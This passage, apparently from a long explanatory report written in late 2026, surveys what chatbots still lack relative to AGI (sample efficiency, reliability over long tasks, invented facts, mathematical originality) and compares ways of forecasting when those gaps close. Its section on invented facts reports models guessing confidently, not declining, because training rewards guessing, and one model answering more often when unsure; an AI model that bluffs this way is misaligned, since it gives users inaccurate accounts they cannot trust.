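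Sutskever thinks, as Moravec did, that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, but not why they also learn mathematics and programming quickly. If pretraining did for a model what evolution did for people, the model should then learn new skills easily. But Patel says developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, and a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person can learn another programming language with far fewer teachers.

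When Patel asked Amodei why companies build practice environments for ordinary office software if models can learn on the fly, he replied that the aim is to train on a broad range of tasks. GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of literary text and generalised badly, while GPT-2 trained on a wide range of web pages and generalised much better. Amodei expects a similar improvement as reinforcement learning covers more kinds of task. His forecast is reasonable, but it is about learning from more data, so it does not address the complaint that models need too much data.

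### Other explanations for the gap

The sensory experience that LeCun emphasises probably doesn't explain why people learn faster than chatbots. Deaf and blind people miss much of it, yet their ability to reason about new problems is often normal, as Gwern notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. Gwern also considers whether children learn faster because they choose what to explore and can ask questions. In theory that could explain the whole gap, but what children actually choose doesn't look especially informative.

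Size may matter as well. The brain has perhaps 150 trillion connections, more than any current model has weights, and larger models need less text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula in which a model's average error at predicting text is

E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. When a developer divides a fixed amount of computing power in the best way, the term for size is about 0.82 times the term for data. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as big without making the total any worse. With β at about 0.28, that reduces the text needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or roughly 8.5. Dwarkesh Podcast rounds this to ten and concludes that size cannot explain a gap of thousands or more. The formula describes networks of the present type, though,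 and a brain-sized network of another type might behave differently.

Developers have also had little reason to train on less text, because it was plentiful. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested how well a model could learn from 200 million tokens, about what a person hears while growing up, if computing power were unlimited. Its best method did as well as the standard one would with about five times as much text. Programs that play video games can reduce the data they need even more. EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, beat the human benchmark on a typical Atari game after about two hours of play by learning a model of the game and practising inside it. The neuroscientist Steven Byrnes objects, in a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, that practice inside a model should also count when programs are compared with people.

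Byrnes also suggests a fairer comparison, in which a known general-purpose learning program gets the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds, videos and books, and then has to learn to drive in 30 hours. He says nobody can make a program do this. The post agrees that a few ideas are still missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of driving. That would be less experience than a teenager has had in total, though nobody has tried it.

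By late 2026, the best models could learn some new things quickly from their context windows, but learning by changing their weights still took enormous amounts of data. This hardly matters for many purposes, because a model can read every public program on GitHub, which no person could do, and its developer spreads the cost over billions of conversations. Needing so much data is a more serious handicap where the data doesn't exist, as with one firm's peculiar habits or a field that is only a month old.

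### A hundred steps at 99%

Small error rates compound over a long job, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 steps, if its mistakes are independent and any mistake ruins the job. Engineers describe improvements in reliability as extra "nines", and each extra nine makes a large difference on long jobs.

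| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

In most jobs, an agent can recover from some of its mistakes. If it makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten in time, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage. It then finishes 100 steps about 90% of the time, as if its reliability per step had risen from 99% to 99.9%. Programming suits this approach because tests reveal many mistakes and the programmer can restore an earlier version. Recovery is harder when the mistake is an email sent to the wrong client.

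To recover from a mistake, an agent must also recognise it and avoid making another. Sutskever described a familiar experience in which a user asks a model to fix a bug, the fix introduces a second bug, and the fix for that one brings back the first. An agent that does this could take extra steps indefinitely without getting closer to finishing.

Another remedy is to do each step three times and take the majority answer. If the attempts were independent, the error rate per step would fall from 1% to about 0.03%, and the agent would complete 100 steps 97% of the time. But attempts by the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. The 86% average for consistent answers on *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that some errors vary from one attempt to the next, and voting can help with those.

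METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how fast reliability has improved. The record in January 2026 was a 50% horizon of five hours, which would imply a 0.23% risk of a fatal mistake each minute if the risk were constant throughout a task. The rough figure for November, 40 hours, would imply a risk of 0.03%. That would be about an eightfold improvement in ten months, though real tasks are not this uniform and METR's are tidier than most work.

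Compounding errors may not be the main obstacle. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who had once blamed the limits of software agents on poor reliability, told Patel in May 2025 that he had probably been wrong. He now gave more weight to their lack of context and their difficulty with complex work.

### Invented facts

Chatbots sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts, which researchers call hallucination. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with difficult questions about subjects such as law, health and software. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the percentage of the remaining questions, including those it declined, that it answers wrongly. The net score rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, with no penalty for declining.

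Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, was about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had hallucination rates of only 4%.

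A model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low hallucination rate. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, and a program that declined every question would score zero. More knowledge doesn't guarantee a low rate either. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by seven points on this benchmark overall, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%, because it answered more often when it was unsure.

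Scoring rules help to explain this. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a model should always guess, because even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Training that rewards correct answers without penalising wrong ones therefore teaches a model to guess rather than decline to answer. Developers can discourage this guessing without adding to the model's knowledge, but the model will then decline some questions it would have got right.

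When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that November, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy, so Fable 5.2's result is a large improvement on a harder test. Chatbots make up fewer answers to ordinary questions than to these, especially when they can search the web. Companies' own figures are harder to interpret. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that the technical document for GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain OpenAI's tests.

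### Proofs and the questions behind them

AI's results in mathematics during 2026 made it much harder to maintain the old complaint that language models only recombine what people have already written. In February, the First Proof challenge set ten research questions that were unlikely to have appeared in training data, and AI systems solved more than half of them within a week, some with human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of dots in a drawing can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published ten more results in August.

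In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, published on 23 August, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that machines still lacked an important ability, one he ranked above proof, which is choosing what to prove. Machines took over calculation in the twentieth century and most routine algebra in the past 40 years, and they are now taking over proof. But a line of 80 characters drawn from 50 symbols can be written in about 10¹³⁶ ways, far more than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach an interesting one by going through them all. Mathematicians somehow find good questions while looking at only a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

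Ord offers a way to measure how much a question contributes. The question "Are there infinitely many prime numbers?" becomes a theorem when someone adds the answer "yes", which is a single bit of information. The question already contained the rest of the theorem. This measure doesn't count the effort of finding the answer, which can take centuries.

Ord values new fields even more than good questions. Nobody could ask about expectation or variance until mathematicians developed probability theory in the seventeenth century, though nothing had prevented the ancients from inventing it. The ideas behind curved and higher-dimensional geometry could have been explained to Euclid in an afternoon, but nobody developed them for another two thousand years. Ord found very little evidence that AI could do work of this kind, though he did not rule it out. He noted that there was no good benchmark for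 asking questions, which also means there is no good reward for training a model to do it.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". Schneier on Security's August 2026 essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

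That judgement no longer holds for proofs. In the autumn, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) accepts Ord's description of what AI lacks, but argues that if a system can solve a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, a great deal of valuable work doesn't need that ability.

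Ord's standard is also far higher than the one in most definitions of AGI. Hardly any mathematicians, let alone well-educated adults in general, have founded a field, and even Euclid missed the ideas that Ord could have drawn for him in the sand. AI's failure to found a field in a few months is therefore weak evidence that it lacks general intelligence. Its lack of good research questions is stronger evidence, since supervisors expect doctoral students to pose decent ones.

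### What would count as a new concept?

The most convincing evidence of originality would be a definition, absent from earlier literature, that an AI system introduced without being asked and that mathematicians then used to state and solve problems they could not have stated before. The researchers would also have to report how many ideas the system produced, because if people picked one good concept out of ten thousand, much of the originality came from the people who picked it.

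Such evidence might appear in a proof. Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group while working out which equations have solutions of a certain form, and the idea turned out to be far more important than the answer. If mathematicians start using definitions from AI proofs in unrelated work, Ord's distinction between proving things and inventing concepts will seem less clear.

Waiting for that could take years. A quicker experiment would be to train a model only on text written before a discovery, such as probability theory, and see whether it finds the idea. Poor sample efficiency makes this difficult, because the text that survives from before 1650 is a tiny fraction of what a capable model needs. Researchers could instead mix a model's questions with mathematicians' questions, hide who wrote each one, and ask experts to choose those worth a year's work. This would only measure how promising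 the experts think the questions are, and they might be wrong.

### One weakness or several?

Sutskever suggests in an interview that poor generalisation could explain most of these weaknesses. A learner that draws the right general lesson from an example needs fewer examples and makes fewer mistakes on slightly unfamiliar problems. He thinks people have a robust inner sense of how well they are doing, which lets a learner driver improve without a teacher marking every turn. A good sense of which ideas are promising might also help a learner choose questions, though he did not claim this.

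*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists generalisation and reliability as separate problems, and several results from 2026 support separating them. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor but invented facts more readily, so bluffing depends partly on what training rewards. Time horizons grew several times over, though Patel said it was unclear whether training had become much more sample-efficient in that period. GPT-6 Astra picked up the rules of unfamiliar games faster than most people, yet an OpenAI researcher said it posed no interesting conjectures. The gaps in learning, reliability and originality should have narrowed together if they had a single cause.

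Better generalisation would still help chatbots learn quickly, work reliably and have original ideas. Poor generalisation seems to come closest to fully explaining why models need so much data. It seems to explain only part of their unreliability, since developers can also reduce mistakes with tests, second attempts and penalties for guessing. There is too little evidence on originality to tell whether models cannot ask good questions or whether nobody has yet found a way to reward them for it.

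## How do forecasters estimate how hard the missing parts are to add?

Nobody can measure how hard an invention is before someone makes it, so forecasters predicting when chatbots will gain a lasting memory, or learn to pose good research questions, have to rely on indirect evidence. They can ask how big an advance the missing ability seems to require, how long researchers have been working on it, or what those researchers expect. A single method can give estimates from 10% to 94% for the same problem, depending on assumptions that the evidence doesn't settle.

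### Sorting gaps by the size of the advance

Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition behind the AGI score, and his co-author Hiscott sorted the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points into three categories, based on the kind of work they thought would supply what was missing (*AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, 2025). "Business-as-usual" research and engineering gradually improves existing methods. A standard breakthrough is an advance on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024. A paradigm shift reshapes the whole field, as happened when developers began training the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, on huge amounts of text.

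They thought ordinary engineering could probably close every gap but one.

| Gap | Why ordinary engineering might be enough |
|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | Scores on part of SPACE, a spatial test, rose from 43.8% (GPT-4o) to 70.8% (GPT-5); people average 88.9% |
| Intuitive physics | General progress tends to raise scores on many tests at once |
| Visual puzzles | The best models score 15 to 40 points higher when they get the same puzzles as text, so the trouble is probably in seeing |
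| Hearing | A start-up, Sesame, had better voice models than the big companies, which may simply have had other priorities |
| Speed | Models get faster and cheaper every year |
| Working memory for images | MindCube scores rose from 38.8% (GPT-4o) to 59.7% (GPT-5) |
| Invented facts | Anthropic's models made up far fewer answers than OpenAI's |

Some of these reasons are much better than others. GPT-5 came out 15 months after GPT-4o and scored 27 points higher on the spatial test. At that pace, models would have closed the remaining gap with people in less than another year. There was no trend to extend for intuitive physics. The best models scored barely above chance on IntPhys 2, and Khoja and Hiscott wrote only that a significant improvement from ordinary work would not surprise them. In 2026, GPT-5.5 still did no better than guessing on Physion++, a related test.

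Long-term memory storage was the exception. Khoja and Hiscott expected it to take a standard breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift. Their evidence was that the leading companies were working on the problem and that some proposed solutions were close to existing methods. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, had suggested updating a model's weights while it works through its context.

Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model with no memory storage can't score above 90%, so the forecast implies at least a 50% chance of the memory breakthrough by the end of 2028. In a later, undated comment on a repost of Khoja and Hiscott's essay, Khoja wrote that the latest models had made him "more confident" in the forecast, but he didn't change either percentage.

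The essay doesn't explain how the categories lead to those percentages. The categories alone can't determine them, because they describe kinds of work, not how long the work takes. Google began developing driverless cars in 2009 and didn't open a fully driverless taxi service to the public until 2020, though a good deal of the work in between was ordinary engineering.

### How often do breakthroughs come?

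To turn a count of breakthroughs into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how often they happen. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, counted one major breakthrough in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3: the use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason. It argued that AGI, which it defined as AI able to replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity, would take at least several more breakthroughs. It concluded that, even in its fast scenario, AGI was hard to imagine before the end of 2028 without unusual luck.

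A single breakthrough in two years is very little evidence about how often breakthroughs happen. The table below illustrates how much that matters. It assumes that breakthroughs arrive at random and gives the chance of getting enough of them in the 3.2 years between Khoja and Hiscott's essay and the end of 2028.

| Average wait for a breakthrough | If AGI takes one | If it takes two | If it takes three |
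|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96% | 83% | 62% |
| 2 years | 80% | 48% | 22% |
| 5 years | 47% | 14% | 3% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they include every breakthrough, whether or not it helps add a missing ability. For example, a major advance in generating video might do nothing for memory.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, lists more missing abilities than Khoja and Hiscott do. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects the ones he named in a January 2025 interview and a later podcast. They include reasoning, long-term memory, world models and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a plan into smaller plans, and those into still smaller ones. He also wanted a system that could invent its own hypotheses, and asked whether one could have invented Go, or come up with relativity from what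 Einstein knew.

Hassabis didn't say how many breakthroughs this would take. The list has five items if long-term memory and continual learning count as one, as he sometimes seems to treat them. The number of breakthroughs could be lower or higher, because one discovery might supply two items and a single item might take three discoveries. In the same interview he said AGI was "probably three to five years away", which, according to the post, is hard to reconcile with so many old, unsolved problems. The post suggests asking people to forecast each problem separately, and says most would probably then expect AGI later.

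### Multiplying the chances

To take an invented example, suppose AGI requires three missing parts, and a forecaster gives them 60%, 80% and 70% chances of arriving by some date. Multiplying these gives a 34% chance of having all three, which is lower than most people would guess from the separate figures.

That answer is correct only if the three chances are independent. If they depend on the same thing, such as the general pace of research, the easier parts might always be ready by the time the hardest one is, and the chance of having all three would be 60%. If success with one part drew people and money away from the others, the chance of having all three could be as low as 10%.

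A formula that works in every case is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

but the later terms are hard to estimate. Imagine that AI is equally likely to be in an easy period, when each of three problems has a 90% chance of being solved, or a hard one, when each has a 30% chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which it is should give each problem 60%, and multiplying those figures gives 22%. But a solution to the first problem would be evidence that the period is an easy one, which raises the chance for the second to 75%. Solutions to both would raise the third to 84%. The correct answer is 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.84, or 38%.

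The forecaster may also be wrong that all three parts are necessary. In the first example, suppose that if the first part doesn't arrive, there is still a 30% chance of managing without it, perhaps because good notes are enough. The chance of getting past that obstacle then rises from 60% to 72% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), and the overall chance rises from 34% to 40%.

The best-known use of this method on AGI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI and had done well in forecasting tournaments. The paper estimates the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than it would cost to hire a person.

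| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
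| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Only the first two steps are about missing abilities, and together they have a 24% chance. The other eight reduce that by a factor of 60, to 0.4%. The largest reduction comes from the cost of computing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve by at most a factor of 100, so the software would probably have to use far less computation than a brain does. The 0.4% is therefore mainly a forecast about hardware, robots and politics. Someone who accepted every number in the table could still expect a model to get a full AGI score much sooner, because the score requires no robots and sets no limit on cost.

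### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had attacked this kind of argument years earlier in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which put Trump's overall chance at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

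Yudkowsky blamed three habits. Forecasters don't imagine vividly enough how different the world would be if the earlier stages had succeeded, so the probabilities they give later stages are too low. They forget other possible routes to the same result. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the first two objections. They said they had described the steps generally enough to cover many routes, and had estimated each step's probability assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. Under that assumption, they expected chip factories to be built far faster than today, but also thought war and regulation more likely. They conceded that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds".

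Yudkowsky's third objection is harder to answer. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had halved the chance of failure at every step, so that a 60% chance of success became 80% and a 90% chance became 95%, their result would have been about 12%, thirty times their actual estimate of 0.4%. Few people can reliably tell a 60% chance from an 80% chance that something new will be invented. An error in the same direction at each step could easily account for most of the difference between the 0.4% estimate and those of the contest judges, which ranged from about 10% to 45%.

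But calling the method a fallacy goes too far. The formula is true, and one person who replied to Yudkowsky recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, had used it all the time. Trump's nomination was also only one example, chosen because it had surprised people. The method is most useful for finding where two forecasters disagree. If one gives memory a 90% chance of being added and the other gives it 30%, they can argue about memory instead of AGI.

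### Solving problems in parallel or in sequence

Forecast dates depend on whether researchers can work on the missing parts at the same time. Suppose three problems each take an average of three years to solve, and the chance of solving each one in any given month stays the same however long people have been trying (statisticians call this an exponential waiting time).

If three teams start together, the first solution arrives after one year on average, because any of the three can come first. The second takes another year and a half and the third another three years, for a total of 5.5 years. If work on each problem can start only after the previous one is solved, the total is nine years. The chance of finishing all three within four years is about 40% in parallel and 15% in sequence.

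By the same arithmetic, Hassabis's timescale was optimistic if his list really contains five separate problems. Even if researchers worked on all five at once, each problem would need an 87% chance of being solved within five years to give an even chance of solving them all in that time. That implies an average wait of less than two and a half years for each problem, although most of them are already decades old.

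Real research doesn't fit this picture very well. One idea might solve several problems together, and then three years on average could be enough for all of them. Solving one problem can also reveal another that nobody had noticed, which would make even nine years too short. And the chance of success probably isn't constant, since researchers learn from failures and get faster computers.

### Counting the years of failure

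Forecasters can also ignore the details of a problem and estimate its difficulty from how long people have failed to solve it. McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, so by 2026 it had gone 37 years without a general solution.

In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for cases like this, using the example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and it assumes at the start that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures in a row, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

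m / (n + m + 1)

With 37 years of failure behind and four years ahead, this comes to 4/42, or about 10%.

But it may be better to count research than years. Hardly anyone was working on large neural networks in 1989, and by 2026 AI was one of the biggest industries in the world. Suppose the total amount of research ever done on the problem doubles every year, and each unit of research is a trial. In four years the total grows to 16 times its present size, so the next four years contain 15 times as much research as the previous 37. The formula then gives 15/16, or 94%. If the total doubles every two years instead, it gives 75%.

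The estimate depends on what is holding up the solution. If researchers need to run many experiments, more money and computers should bring it closer. If they need a rare insight, extra people may mostly repeat one another's work. The estimate also depends on how much of the new money goes to the problem. The Effective Altruism Forum post about Hassabis argues that most of it pays for larger versions of existing models, and very little for the new science he says is missing.

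In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied the same idea to AGI as a whole. AI became a field of research at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956 and had not produced AGI by the end of 2020, about 64 years later. Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance that researchers will develop AGI in the following 16 years.

Davidson thinks this is too high because the rule is absurdly hopeful at the start. With no failures to go on, it gives the first trial a 50% chance, so someone using it in 1956 would have expected AGI within a year as readily as not. His alternative is to choose a lower starting chance, 1/X, by looking at similar cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. In its simplest form, the rule becomes

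m / (X + n + m − 1)

which is the same as Laplace's when X is 2. Davidson favoured starting chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. With 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. For catastrophic forgetting, an illustrative starting chance of 1 in 50 would reduce Laplace's 10% for the next four years to about 4%.

He then tried other definitions of a trial. With the same starting assumptions, he got 8% when he counted growth in researchers' total work and 15% when he counted growth in the computing power used for AI. His overall estimate, which combined the different versions and allowed for AGI being impossible, was 8%, but he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

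Davidson asked what someone isolated since 1956 should believe about AGI if they had heard only how much effort was going into AI and that it had not yet produced AGI. His 8% estimate deliberately leaves out what the models themselves can do, so it was only a starting point. A more lasting result is that decades of failure are weaker evidence than they seem. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, 64 years of failure lower the chance for the next year only to 1 in 364. Anyone who thinks a problem is nearly hopeless therefore needs a reason other than past failures.

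### Extending a trend and adding the gaps

Base rates don't account for how much progress there has been, and a benchmark's trend line leaves out whatever the benchmark doesn't test. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to deal with both problems in *Timelines Forecast*, part of the research behind *AI 2027*. They predicted something narrower than AGI, which was when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

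They began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had timed people for up to eight hours. The best AI score was about 0.6, and they took the best human score to be roughly 1.5. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past records, and it reached 1.5 in 2026.

A system that did this well would still have done so only on short, tidy tasks that a program could score. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore listed the gaps between such a system and a superhuman coder, and estimated how many months each would take to close at the pace of progress in 2024. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same.

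| Gap | Lifland's median in months (80% range) | FutureSearch's median in months |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 (2–144) | 12.7 |
| Very large programs | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no automatic tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 2 |
| Work specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 (1–48) | 13.5 |
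| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 (1–30) | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the medians** | **42.5** | **74.6** |

A computer program then picked a value for each gap at random from these ranges, added the values up and repeated this thousands of times. Because the gaps are not independent, it linked the values so that when one was large, the others tended to be large too. It also assumed that AI would speed up research as the gaps closed. For example, if 40 months of work remain and the pace rises smoothly from its 2024 level to four times that, the work takes only about 22 months.

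In April 2025, the median forecasts were 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. The ranges were very wide. Lifland's 80% range, for example, ran from 2025 to beyond 2050.

The main criticism is that most of the calculation consists of guesses about systems that did not exist. For example, to estimate the delay from vague instructions, Lifland guessed that losing automatic scoring would add between one and 18 months, multiplied that by two to ten because real work is vaguer still, and reduced the result because earlier progress would already have provided much of the needed improvement. He then asked a chatbot to combine the ranges. Jurkovic used some data from METR's tests, in which models had reached a given success rate on messy tasks seven to 15 months after reaching it on tidy ones. But he still chose his estimate of three months by intuition, and it was half of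 Lifland's figure and a sixth of FutureSearch's.

The benchmark also had less influence than the method suggests. In the simulation, each forecaster replaced the date from the fitted curve with their own range of dates, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The curve depended on a guess that scores would level off at around 2.0. With a limit of 1.4, the curve would never have reached the target.

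Another weak point was how the forecasters extended METR's time horizons. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, starting from 4.5 months. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 45 months, so the time horizon would become infinite in less than four years, whether it started at 15 minutes or a millionth of a second. This problem affected the method in the table less than a simpler one that relied on time horizons alone, because the gaps made up much of the total.

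In May 2025, Lifland revised the model after criticism, and his median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest single cause was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. No new AI system caused the 15-month change, so it gives some idea of how much such a date depends on how someone builds the model.

The *AI 2027* forecasters have since changed their methods. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to fully automated programming, or whether any finite one would. It added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up the companies' own engineers. But three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that even under the forecasters'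 most aggressive model, the speed-up in AI research they now believed was happening had less than a 4% chance.

### Asking the researchers

Surveys collect the judgement of people who work on AI, so they don't need a model. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, which asks researchers about two similar milestones. One is "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is "full automation of labor", meaning that people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

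According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's estimate. It gave a 50% chance that they will be able to do every job by 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year difference must come from what respondents thought of when they read each question.

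Answers also depend on whether the survey asks for the year by which something has a 50% chance of happening, or for its chance of happening by a given year. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that combining the answers takes further judgement. Each person gives only three points on a probability curve, so an analyst has to choose a type of curve to fit them and then a way to combine the curves. Suppose five researchers put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 5%, 10%, 20%, 80% and 90%. An analyst could honestly report either the average, 41%, or the median, 20%.

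A survey published in March 2025 addressed missing parts more directly by asking how likely it was that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and 76% of respondents thought it was unlikely or very unlikely.

The survey question was about methods, not dates, although news reports often treated the result as a vote against AGI arriving soon. Khoja and Hiscott expect AGI within a few years but could have voted with the majority, because they think memory will require a breakthrough. The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models were only a few months old when the survey came out, and people who saw them as a new approach could have answered differently from those who saw them as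 an extension of existing ones.

Newer surveys ask about specific events, so their answers can be checked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave 81%, and another quarter gave only 30%. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem of this kind was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, an OpenAI system produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

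Todd compared a range of forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been too cautious as well. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models had reached 94% by September 2026.

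Those misses are a good reason to distrust forecasts of late dates for problems that a program can mark, which include most of mathematics and competitive programming. They are weaker evidence about lasting memory or open-ended work, where models get much less feedback. Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now, and they were right. The effect may be small because companies take years to adopt a new technology, or because the abilities that chatbots still lack matter more in most jobs than in mathematics.

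## How well have past lists of missing abilities held up?

Any forecast that counts the gaps between chatbots and AGI depends on having the right list of gaps. Several older lists are specific enough to check against the models of late 2026.

### What GPT-4 lacked in 2023

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of GPT-4. They thought the model could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI, but they also listed eight areas in which it would have to improve.

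Some of the researchers' examples already look dated. GPT-4 gave the wrong number of primes between 150 and 250 if it answered immediately, but the right number if it listed them first. Its context window held about 8,000 tokens, and they weren't sure such a model could follow the plot of a book.

Continual learning has changed least. Bubeck and colleagues complained that GPT-4's weights stayed fixed after training and that fine-tuning could damage the model, and both complaints still apply to chatbots in general use. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI learns from experience, and reported that models struggled. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, but as Forrester noted, Astra also loses what it has learned when a run ends.

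In a 2023 study of cognitive biases, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered most of the trick questions that people often get wrong. Many such questions are famous, though, so they may have been in GPT-4's training data.

In this table, "closed" means the best models no longer have the problem as Bubeck and colleagues described it, and "open" means the problem remains much as it was.

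| What GPT-4 lacked | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing when it is guessing | Narrowed | Artificial Analysis found hallucination rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon but about 57% for Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Long-term memory | Narrowed | OpenAI reports 96.3% retrieval from up to a million tokens, but memory between sessions still relies on stored text |
| Continual learning | Open | Epoch AI found that models struggled to learn from experience |
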